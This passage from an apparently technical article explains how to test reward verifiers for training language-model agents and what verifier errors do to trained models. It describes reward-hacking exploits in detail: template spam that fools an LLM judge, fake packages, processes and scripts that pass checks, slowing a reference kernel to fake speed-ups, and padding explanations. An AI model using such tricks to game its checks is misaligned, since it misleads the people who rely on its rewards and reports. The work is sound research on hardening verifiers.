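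For the second stage, the team collected 450 runs by agents using various models, and people labelled each one a success or a failure. The table compares the verifier with a simpler alternative, a language model that received all the agent's actions and criteria in one prompt.

| Verifier | Agreed with the human label | Share of passed runs that were real successes | Share of real successes that it passed |
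|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Full verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Full verifier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Almost half of the runs that the model passed on its own were failures. The percentages are consistent only if roughly a third of the 450 runs succeeded, so the model alone must have accepted about a third of the failed runs, while the full verifier with the same model accepted fewer than one in a hundred. Asking the model narrow questions and leaving the rest to code seems to have made a large difference.

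The verifier rejected 5% of successful runs when Llama was the judge and 11% with either of the other models. The team had written the prompts for Llama, so it may not be a better judge in general. But replacing one component can double the false-rejection rate, so the whole suite needs to run again after any such change. This also applies to ordinary software. In GitLab's *Draft*, a proposed change to the company's collection of Semgrep rules, the same rule tests pass with Semgrep 1.74 and fail with 1.75.

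Neither stage prepared the team for the exploit mentioned earlier, in which code in an agent's answers overwhelmed the language-model judge. It appeared when the team used an early version of the verifier as a reward. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user shared the most calendar events. Its message opened with a sentence about counting the events for each contact, followed by the heading "Most Common Contact (by events)" and a long string of nested template commands. The judge passed the message even though it never named anyone.

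The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent looks things up and then sends one message with the answer. That message is the only change the agent makes, so the exact comparisons could test little beyond whether it was sent, and the judge effectively decided the reward alone. Requiring both code and a judge to approve a run protects against a bad judge only when the code tests something substantial. A suite for a mixed verifier should therefore include wrong runs that pass all the coded tests, so that only the judge can reject them.

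A suite made from ordinary agents' runs would probably not have included such a message, because agents rarely write one unless training has rewarded something similar. The team responded by having the judge also assess whether each message's style was sensible, whatever the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments, but they give no figures, and the new test also relies on a language model. Answers to these search tasks are short and easy to verify, so another option would be to make the agent put its answer in a separate field and have code compare it with the reference.

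## Searching for loopholes by program and deciding when a check is ready

A hand-written suite covers only the loopholes its authors thought of. A program can try thousands more outputs, and a language model can generate new attacks. Neither can prove that a check has no loopholes left, so someone still has to decide when to stop searching.

### Comparing two checks on altered outputs

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for mistakes. When the program is a check, the hard part is knowing which verdicts are mistakes. Differential testing helps by comparing the check with a second program, called the reference check, that ought to give the same verdicts. The check's author runs both and examines the outputs on which they disagree. The reference check can be stricter and much slower than the one meant for training.

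Ray combined the two methods. For the question 6 × 7, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take a correct output, such as "Final answer: 42".
2. Alter it in several named ways. Adding a contradiction might give "Final answer: 42. Final answer: 48." Dropping the marker gives "I get 42", and changing the notation gives "Final answer: 84/2". Label each result right or wrong from the written rule.
3. Run both checks on every output and save the verdicts.
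4. Inspect every disagreement.
5. Fix the fault, then rerun both checks on kinds of alteration that played no part in the repair.

An output that the check accepts and the reference rejects may be a loophole. If the check rejects "84/2" and the reference accepts it, the check is probably too strict. The labels catch faults that comparing the check with the reference would miss because both make the same mistake.

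When a faulty check and a strict one disagree on an output, altering that output is also a good way to find more disagreements. Ray kept the outputs that fooled the faulty checks but not the strict ones, and altered them again. In the next round, every case fooled the faulty checks. Because the procedure had selected for such outputs, the 100% rate doesn't measure how common they are, but it does show that rewording an exploit rarely stopped it from working.

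### Ray's faulty checks

Ray deliberately added the short parsing and testing mistakes described earlier to three checks, then tested them. He ran each experiment ten times on different samples of cases.

| Check | Wrong outputs per run | False-acceptance rate, faulty check | False-acceptance rate, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Tool calls in JSON | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
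| Code | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

He then added the fixes one at a time.

| Check | Fix added | Wrong outputs still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | None (takes the first number) | 100 of 120 |
| | Require a final-answer marker | 28 of 120 |
| | Reject contradictory answers | 28 of 120 |
| | Compare numbers tightly | 0 of 120 |
| Tool calls | None (looks only for required keys) | 437 of 500 |
| | Compare the tool's name | 374 of 500 |
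| | Compare argument values | 187 of 500 |
| | Reject unexpected keys | 124 of 500 |
| | Reject duplicate keys | 62 of 500 |
| | Parse the whole output | 0 of 500 |
| Code | None (accepts printed text) | 55 of 100 |
| | Compare the returned value | 26 of 100 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 of 100 |
| | Check the function's name | 0 of 100 |
| | Add a time limit | 0 of 100 |

The size of each drop depends on which outputs Ray's program generated, so the table doesn't give a general ranking of the fixes. He used eight kinds of faulty tool call on 500 cases, or about 62 of each kind, and the drops in that part of the table are all close to multiples of 62. Each fix there seems to have removed one or more whole kinds. If the program had generated twice as many duplicate keys, the fix for them would have looked twice as effective. Rejecting contradictions removed nothing here, perhaps because the marker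 requirement had already caught those cases, but it could still matter on other outputs.

Ray planted the bugs, chose the alterations and wrote the strict checks, so the high rates don't estimate how often real checks fail. "Strict" only means that these checks rejected all the wrong outputs in these sets. An alteration he didn't think of might pass both versions.

Exploits were easy to find from the reward alone in that toy setting. Ray drew outputs from a fixed pool of templates until one exploited the check. Two draws were enough in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. Ray found no exploits in any trial against the strict checks. The pool contained many exploits, so a real model would probably need more attempts.

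He also used two simple optimisers to maximise the reward. One was the template search described earlier. The other gave each template a single adjustable weight and raised the weights of templates that earned reward, a minimal version of the policy-gradient methods used on language models. The table shows their final rounds, counting an output as correct if it passed the strict check.

| Optimiser | Task | Reward from faulty check | Share correct | Share correct when trained on strict check |
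|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Maths | 0.967 | 0.154 | 0.762 |
| Template search | Tool calls | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.792 |
| Weighted templates | Maths | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.906 |
| Weighted templates | Tool calls | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.916 |

Ray also reports that reward and correctness matched exactly under the strict checks, but this was guaranteed because the same check supplied both numbers. Comparing the last two columns is more informative, since the same optimiser produced about five times as many correct outputs once the faults were gone.

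### Four numbers and their denominators

Ray gave some of the same cases to three existing open-source validators. Two check maths (Math-Verify and one built on the algebra library SymPy), and the third, jsonschema, checks whether JSON data has the required structure. For each, he reported false acceptance (the share of wrong outputs that passed), false rejection (the share of correct outputs that were rejected), acceptance (the share of all outputs that passed) and coverage (the share of all outputs that the validator parsed).

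| Validator | False acceptance | False rejection | Acceptance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy check | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No correct cases | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

jsonschema's coverage shows that it parsed none of the cases, so the test never reached the validation. Its false acceptance score was still perfect, as it would be for a check that crashed on every input. Ray's set also had no correct tool calls. Including some would have exposed the problem at once, because jsonschema would presumably have rejected them too.

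Math-Verify's ten false acceptances were the unmarked answers discussed earlier. The SymPy check rejected those ten and accepted all 40 correct outputs, but it couldn't parse 24 of the 100 outputs. Before choosing the SymPy check, an author should find out whether a model might write correct answers in the formats it couldn't parse.

The four numbers are the minimum needed to compare two versions of a check, though none of them measures selection error, the chance that a check prefers the worse of two outputs. Each number should be reported with its counts, since "0%" could mean none of 5,000 or none of 4.

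### Sampling from the model that will be trained

Templates may look nothing like what a model writes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, applied differential testing to a model's own outputs. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise, which Zhang used as the reference check. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each exercise, then measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

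This audit predicted which exercises would reward suspect programs during training. On the 77 training exercises that it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlation between an exercise's audit score and its share of suspect rewards was 0.80, and it was 0.81 and 0.70 for two other model families. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Someone with thousands of tasks could use an audit like this to repair or leave out the worst ones before training.

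But a disagreement doesn't prove that the check is wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment, and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or followed a different convention. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more such cases.

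EleutherAI had a similar surprise in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit and paired each exploitable check with a secure one. During training, it used the gap between the two rewards to measure hacking. Many of the gaps turned out to come from programs with ordinary bugs that the exploitable checks had too few tests to catch. These are also false acceptances, but fixing them requires more tests, whereas fixing a planted exploit requires changing the check's code.

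### Having a model attack the check

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three language models to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The tasks came from five command-line agent benchmarks. The attackers saw each task but not the code of its check. Another model separated the exploits from real solutions, and people who reviewed the first 49 tasks it flagged found no errors. The attackers got past the checks on 323 tasks, or 16%.

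*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up from an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), attributes the same 3,632 exploit runs to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, one of the benchmarks. In the Terminal-Bench family, which contains overlapping versions, the first paper counts 85 and the second 171. The papers also give different totals for the tasks audited, so the exact share is uncertain.

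One of the tasks is to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed its check in three ways, each of which has to be blocked separately: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right name, and replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected lines.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop in which a "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to beat the check. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model edits the check to block the exploit, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. The edit stays only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails or after ten rounds. They let the hacker read the check's code, which an agent in training normally can't do, to make up for its being weaker than the models the check would later grade.

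They tried it on KernelBench, where the reward depends on how much faster a GPU program runs than a reference version. One hacker raised this ratio by slowing the reference down, and reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code did not find that trick in 49 attempts. After the repairs, the success rate fell from 62% to zero for attacks based on published exploits, and from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks.

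The finished check also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the team had used one fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking it. After the team relaxed two of the repairs, the check accepted 92% to 98% of honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model acted as the solver, the loop cut the stronger model's success from 39% to 17%, but honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%.

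A hacker can fail simply because it is weak. In one KernelBench variant, the hacker couldn't read the code and the tasks didn't share repairs. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found no more exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 then beat the repaired check in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

Zeng and colleagues first moved the check into a separate container that receives only a list of permitted files. This setup is close to the imaginary unalterable machine used to distinguish tampering from loopholes, so their results roughly show how much each contributes. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

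| | Original | After isolating the check | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked, seeing only the task | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Attacks that worked, given published exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Attacks that worked, given the check's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93% | 94% | 91% |

Most of the published exploits replaced programs that the check relied on, so isolation stopped many of them. Isolation did little against an attacker who had read the check. Even after up to 15 rounds of repair, at a cost of about $1.45 per task, such an attacker succeeded at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks. An agent in training usually can't read the check, but it gets far more than three attempts.

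After every repair, the team replayed a saved collection of honest solutions and had a model solve the task again, to make sure that honest work still passed. Without these safeguards and a review of each repair, the pass rate for honest solutions fell to 71%. The new attempt can catch errors that the saved solutions miss. In an image-classification task, all 11 saved solutions passed a repaired check, but a new, correct program failed because it needed a file that the repair had blocked.

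### Confirming the exploits

An attacker told to write a wrong solution may write a correct one. In a later version of his audit, Rajan found that for three of the 14 tasks he had counted as hackable, the only accepted solutions were the developers' own fix or a trivial rewording of it. This lowered the count to 11 of 49 tasks, or 22%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate averaged 58% over three runs, and 35 of the 49 tasks were hacked in at least one run. A hackability rate therefore means little unless the report also names the attacker and gives the number of attempts.

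Rajan now runs each passing patch and the developers' fix on the same inputs, and counts the patch as wrong only if the two behave differently. This can still overcount, because two valid fixes may differ on inputs that nobody specified. In 22% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch differed from the developers' fix on an input described in the bug report. This figure is safer because it leaves out differences that appeared only on unspecified inputs.

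Attacks and mutations also find different faults. For 40 scientific computing tasks, Rajan took correct outputs and corrupted them by scaling, adding noise or deleting values. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables with missing coordinates. His single-attempt attacks had beaten none of these five graders, and a more persistent agent had failed on the four it finished. Attackers look for ways to avoid work, so they can overlook a tolerance that is too wide.

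### Generating hard tests

When the check is a set of tests, the search can look for inputs that expose wrong programs. Random inputs are often too easy. Suppose a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow method that walks each path separately may finish in time on random trees, whose paths tend to be short, but it times out on a tree that is one long chain.

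*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such inputs in programming contests. GPT-4o first writes ten small inputs, then writes programs that generate larger ones. Some of these programs draw values from the allowed range or produce inputs for each possible type of answer, such as "yes" and "no". For the hardest inputs, GPT-4o describes several flawed solutions, works out which inputs would make each one fail or run too slowly, and writes a program to generate them.

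Another generated program removes invalid inputs. The expected outputs come from up to eight correct solutions written by people, and the team keeps a problem's tests only if two of those solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generation cost about $0.23 per problem.

The team compared the tests with official verdicts on programs by a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,253 problems. TACO is an older dataset.

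| Tests | Accepted programs that were correct | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61% | 79% |
| Inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 42% | 92% |
| With ordinary generators added | 65% | 92% |
| With generators aimed at flawed solutions added | 79% | 92% |

The aimed generators made a large difference while rejecting almost no additional correct programs. The middle column also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes, so it isn't a false-acceptance rate. The same full set of tests scored 93% on programs by GPT-4o, which makes fewer mistakes. It scored only 56% on the smaller model's programs for the hardest problems, so nearly half the programs it accepted there were wrong.

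In a small training comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.5% of 105 new problems on the first try before training, 39.4% after training with these tests, and 37.0% after training with TACO's. These differences are slight. The method also needs existing correct solutions, which are often available on contest sites but not for most agent tasks.

### What a clean sample can't rule out

Suppose an author examines 100 random outputs from a model and finds no false acceptances. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0295, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be almost 3%. For any large sample with no false acceptances, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

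That is 3% of all outputs. If only 30 of the 100 outputs were wrong, only those 30 could have been falsely accepted, and the false acceptance rate among wrong outputs could be as high as 9.5%.

Small samples from individual tasks rule out even less. One of Zhang's exercises showed no leak in the audit, yet more than half of the programs rewarded on it in training failed the extra tests. Only four of the 16 audit programs had passed the original tests, and Zhang calculates that finding no errors in four programs is compatible with a true error rate of 60%.

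A model also makes far more attempts during training than an audit examines. Suppose it uses some loophole once in 10,000 attempts. An audit of 100 outputs has about a 1% chance of including an example (1 − 0.9999^100). A training run of 400 steps with 512 attempts per step has 204,800 attempts, so the loophole should appear about 20 times even if its rate never rises. Each use can earn reward, which may make the loophole more common.

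The author would need to examine about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing this loophole at least once. Nobody will read that many, but a reference check can process them all, so people only need to review the outputs on which the two checks disagree.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the queries that come closest to producing a behaviour to estimate how the risk grows as a model answers more queries. Its forecasts assume that later queries resemble the ones tested. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a forecast made before training, like the 3% bound, would describe only the starting model.

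Hand-written and mutated cases can't support a bound of this kind, however many there are, because they aren't a random sample of the outputs the check will face. A hundred clean results show only that the check handled those hundred cases. But such cases can find a one-in-10,000 loophole without relying on chance, so an author needs both kinds of evidence and should report them separately.

### A release rule

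A team should write its release rule before testing starts, when nobody is yet impatient to train. Based on the evidence above, a check would be ready for training only if:

1. It gives the correct verdict on every labelled case, including the hidden ones, and has no known loophole that remains open.
2. Someone has traced every disagreement with the reference check to a fault in one of the checks or an ambiguity in the rule, and the repaired check has passed kinds of mutation that played no part in the repair.
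3. A model at least as strong as the one in training has attacked the current version, with access to its code and a budget fixed in advance, and has found no confirmed exploit.
4. Saved honest solutions of several designs still pass, and so do fresh ones.
5. People or an end-state check have examined a random sample of outputs from the starting model and found no false acceptances. The false-rejection rate is below a limit that the team set beforehand.
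6. Coverage is high enough that the other results mean something.

Any edit to the check restarts the third condition, because the results of attacking an old version are weak evidence about the new one. The search itself is also worth testing, by planting a loophole in a copy of the check and seeing whether the search finds it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in agent tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one.

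The ledger-based refund check fails the first condition, since the run with $150 in store credit is still an open case. Suppose the shop decides that credit counts, the author repairs the check, and it then meets all six conditions. The release note should also record what remains unknown:

| Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All labelled and mutated runs got the correct verdict | Kinds of run that nobody wrote or generated |
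| No false acceptances in 300 random runs from the starting model | Loopholes used in up to about 1% of runs, and anything the model starts doing during training |
| No confirmed exploit in 50 attacks by a named model | What a stronger or more persistent attacker would find |
| No unexplained disagreement with the reference check | Faults that both checks share, such as another way to pay a customer that neither ledger records |

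## What a check's errors do to the trained model

A check that meets every release condition will still make some mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. In one experiment, flipping a fifth of the verdicts at random barely reduced the trained model's performance. In another, a single flaw planted in an otherwise perfect check drove a model's accuracy almost to zero. These results are compatible because random errors change from one attempt to the next, while a flaw in the code gives the same output the same wrong verdict every time.

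### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they randomly selected groups of attempts at the same exercise, with a fixed probability, and flipped every test result in the selected groups. They repeated the random selection each time an exercise came up. For an 8-billion-parameter model, flipping the results in up to 20% of groups lowered the average score on new exercises by less than 1 percentage point. Flipping 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and flipping 40% lowered it sharply.

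This work doesn't establish an exact threshold for how much noise training tolerates, though later papers often cite it as evidence that training tolerates 15%. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and there were only 90 new exercises.

Simple arithmetic explains the tolerance. When every reward in a group flips, every advantage A changes sign. If the chance of a flip is p, the average advantage is

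(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal size. At 50% it vanishes. (This ignores clipping, which limits the size of each update, and a format penalty that the researchers never flipped.)

Scattered errors lowered the final score more than errors that affected a whole group. Flipping 10% of groups left the score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 without noise. Flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it to 0.863, and flipping 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.852, though each figure comes from only two runs. A scattered error changes which attempts in a group look best instead of simply reversing the update.

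*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper by Rad and colleagues, gives a general condition for learning from a check that errs at random. The condition depends on Youden's index, or J, which is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A check that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. In the paper's model of training, wrong answers disappear if J is above zero and displace correct ones if J is below zero. If J is exactly zero, training has no overall tendency toward either. When J is positive, random errors mainly affect how fast the model learns, not the final result.

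Real training has a limited budget, though, and often penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Gupta and Joshi explain that slower learning can then become a lasting loss in performance. They cite one study with both features in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

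Researchers also disagree about which kind of random error is worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) on grade-school word problems, in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. Rad and colleagues found the opposite on code. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The tasks differ and the gap on code is small, so these results are a weak basis for deciding which kind of error to fix. Neither experiment covers false acceptances that a model can learn to cause.

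### Why persistent errors don't average out

Suppose that, before training, two checks each accept every correct output and 1% of the model's wrong ones. The first errs at random, so a model that kept repeating a wrong output would earn an average reward of 0.01. The second accepts every wrong output that contains a certain word and rejects the rest. A wrong output with that word therefore earns a reward of 1, as much as a correct one, and the model can learn to write more of them.

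Both checks start with a J of 0.99. The random check's J stays at that value during training. The word-triggered check's error rate rises as the model adds the word to more of its wrong outputs, and its J falls to zero once all of them contain it. A J measured before training therefore describes only the starting model, and the theory's guarantee that wrong answers will die out no longer holds.

Egashira and colleagues, who planted the "Certainly" and "python" flaws in an arithmetic check, sort the results into three kinds. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as good as with a perfect check. In a plateau, it improves but stops short of that level. In a collapse, it gets worse. Moderate random errors caused delays. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect check, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

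To find out why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they calculated a conditional advantage, the average true advantage of outputs that contain it. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than other attempts at the same problem. The outcome depended on this value and on how common the phrase was before training.

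| | Outputs with the phrase are better than average | Outputs with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Usually a plateau | Collapse |
| Less common before training | The phrase spreads along with correct work, then a plateau | The phrase becomes rarer and has little effect |

The experiment used only phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs, so it is weak evidence about a loophole that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

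A check with a lower error rate can do more harm than one with a higher rate. When the arithmetic check accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, training reached a plateau. The researchers then halved the accepted range by accepting errors on only one side. The narrower check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the reward kept pushing its estimates in one direction.

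Errors that nobody planted can have similar effects. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that ran their tests with a language model that predicted the test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score ended at 0.869, close to the result with real tests. These are single runs, but they show why the tolerance for random flips shouldn't be assumed to extend to a judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted stock openings, after which 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

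### Persistent false rejections

Persistent false rejections usually do less harm, because triggering them earns nothing and the model can often learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tested this with a check that rejected every answer in English. Almost no answer earned a reward at first, but the models found ways around the rule and then improved at arithmetic. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

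Accuracy eventually recovered, so by their measure this was only a delay. But a false rejection can change how a model behaves without lowering its score, and someone who asks a question in English would probably object to an answer in Chinese. If the check rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't work around it and learns nothing from those questions.

Ordinary false rejections also harm training. *TinyV* (2025) studies the correct maths answers that a rule-based check rejects during training. If the check rejects all the correct attempts in a group, the group provides no learning signal. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with the rules alone averaged 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model reconsidered the rejected answers. They do not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers, which matters because Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that training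 can exploit a judge added for this purpose.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang studied persistent false acceptances in tests that are in real use. Zhang trained one set of models with the original MBPP tests as the reward and another with the extra MBPP+ tests. Both sets trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Before seeing any results, Zhang decided to count a loss of 1.5 points on new exercises as harm.

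The weak tests inflated the reward but barely affected the trained models. Average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests. On 292 new exercises scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points. The overall results for two other model families also stayed within the 1.5-point limit.

However, training with either set of tests raised scores on new exercises by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

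The weak tests rewarded wrong code, mostly on the exercises that Zhang's audit had flagged before training. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only suspect programs had a positive advantage.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them a new exploit. Suspect programs made up about 15% of rewarded ones early in training, and that share hardly changed. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent sources of wrong code and kept only the programs that passed the weak tests. On nine of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. On the largest source, all 55 programs with verified bugs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit.

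Doubling the training to 800 steps in the other two families produced no growth either. The evidence is good for one family, but for Llama the experiment would have had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

These results differ from the "python" collapse, probably because writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a buggy program that passes one MBPP exercise usually gets no reward on the next. Wrong answers that the check accepted on only one problem also mostly disappeared in *Wrong the Same Way*.

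The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short. Unlike these models, a larger one might find a habit that works on many exercises. Some evidence also points to harm. In the main family, the models trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse on new exercises whose original tests were weak. But five exercises accounted for 60% of that gap, and one of the other families showed the opposite effect.

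### An experiment with an exact check

Zhang's extra tests were sometimes wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem with their access-policy task, where a program can compute the true score exactly. Each policy is a list of rules about ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can evaluate them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

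The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites). Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, which combine to about 0.55. An explanation that cites only two of the three scores 0.8.

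The team then built seven kinds of faulty check. One, the sufficiency check, tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It gives the eight-feature explanation a full score and the two-feature explanation a lower one, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, the faulty check scores the worse one higher. A tie counts as half an error. The researchers measured it on prepared explanations, without using the model they were going to train. They also recorded whether the check was optimistic, scoring explanations too high on average, or pessimistic, scoring them too low.

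The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each check for 150 steps. Its true score on new policies was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Check | What it gets wrong | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
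| Recall-only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
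| Language-model judge | Sometimes misidentifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a different set of prepared cases.)

The model exploited the sufficiency check by padding its explanations, which raised the average number of cited features from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The team added the recall-only check to see whether another optimistic check would have the same effect. It did, and that check's score reached 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

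The outcome-only check failed differently. It ranked explanations no better than chance, and it gave the model little to learn from because almost every attempt passed. The model's true score stayed close to its starting value, but the score can also drift under such a check. In one later run with the same kind of check, the final true score was 0.094 below that of a model trained on the exact check, while the reward stayed near its maximum.

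Noise looks much more harmful here than in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, partly because the two experiments define a 15% noise rate differently. Arunkumar and colleagues applied the noise separately to each of ten features, so about 80% (1 − 0.85^10) of explanations contained at least one misreading.

Other checks gave many wrong scores but did no measurable harm. After training, the check with an outdated policy scored the model's explanations more than 0.3 below their true value. It still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and group-relative training depends mostly on ranking. A check's average error can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the model.

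The researchers summarised the results with a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

Damage here means how far the final true score falls below the average with the exact check. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic ranking error did about 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one. This is probably because the model can exploit an optimistic check, while a pessimistic check mostly fails to reward good work. The team fitted the formula after these runs, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

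### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different training software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten runs, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. The damage was smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic checks still looked worse, but the interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

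The team tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for it. As predicted, the damage was greater when Phi started with a higher true score. It was a negligible 0.017 when Phi started at 0.672, and 0.087 when more preparation raised the starting score to 0.764. A model may need some competence before it can exploit a check, which is another reason not to rely on a clean result from a weak model.

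They also used 14 real public access policies. A model that had learned to pad kept doing so on held-out policies from this set, citing nearly every relevant feature and many irrelevant ones. It still had the highest combined score of any model tested, because long lists happened to score well on the real policies. Training on the real policies was uninformative because they were so easy that even the exact check gave no learning signal on 85 of 150 steps. No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters.

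### Why audits help

Moya and colleagues offer a theory of when accepted errors become more common. They assume a fixed check that never rejects a correct output, and they treat training as a smooth process without sampling noise. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely. The share q grows exactly when

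(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also pushes the model towards accepted errors. This may happen with padding, since a model that learns to include every necessary feature also moves towards citing everything. If the first term is negative enough, q shrinks, so the theory doesn't predict that every accepted error will spread.

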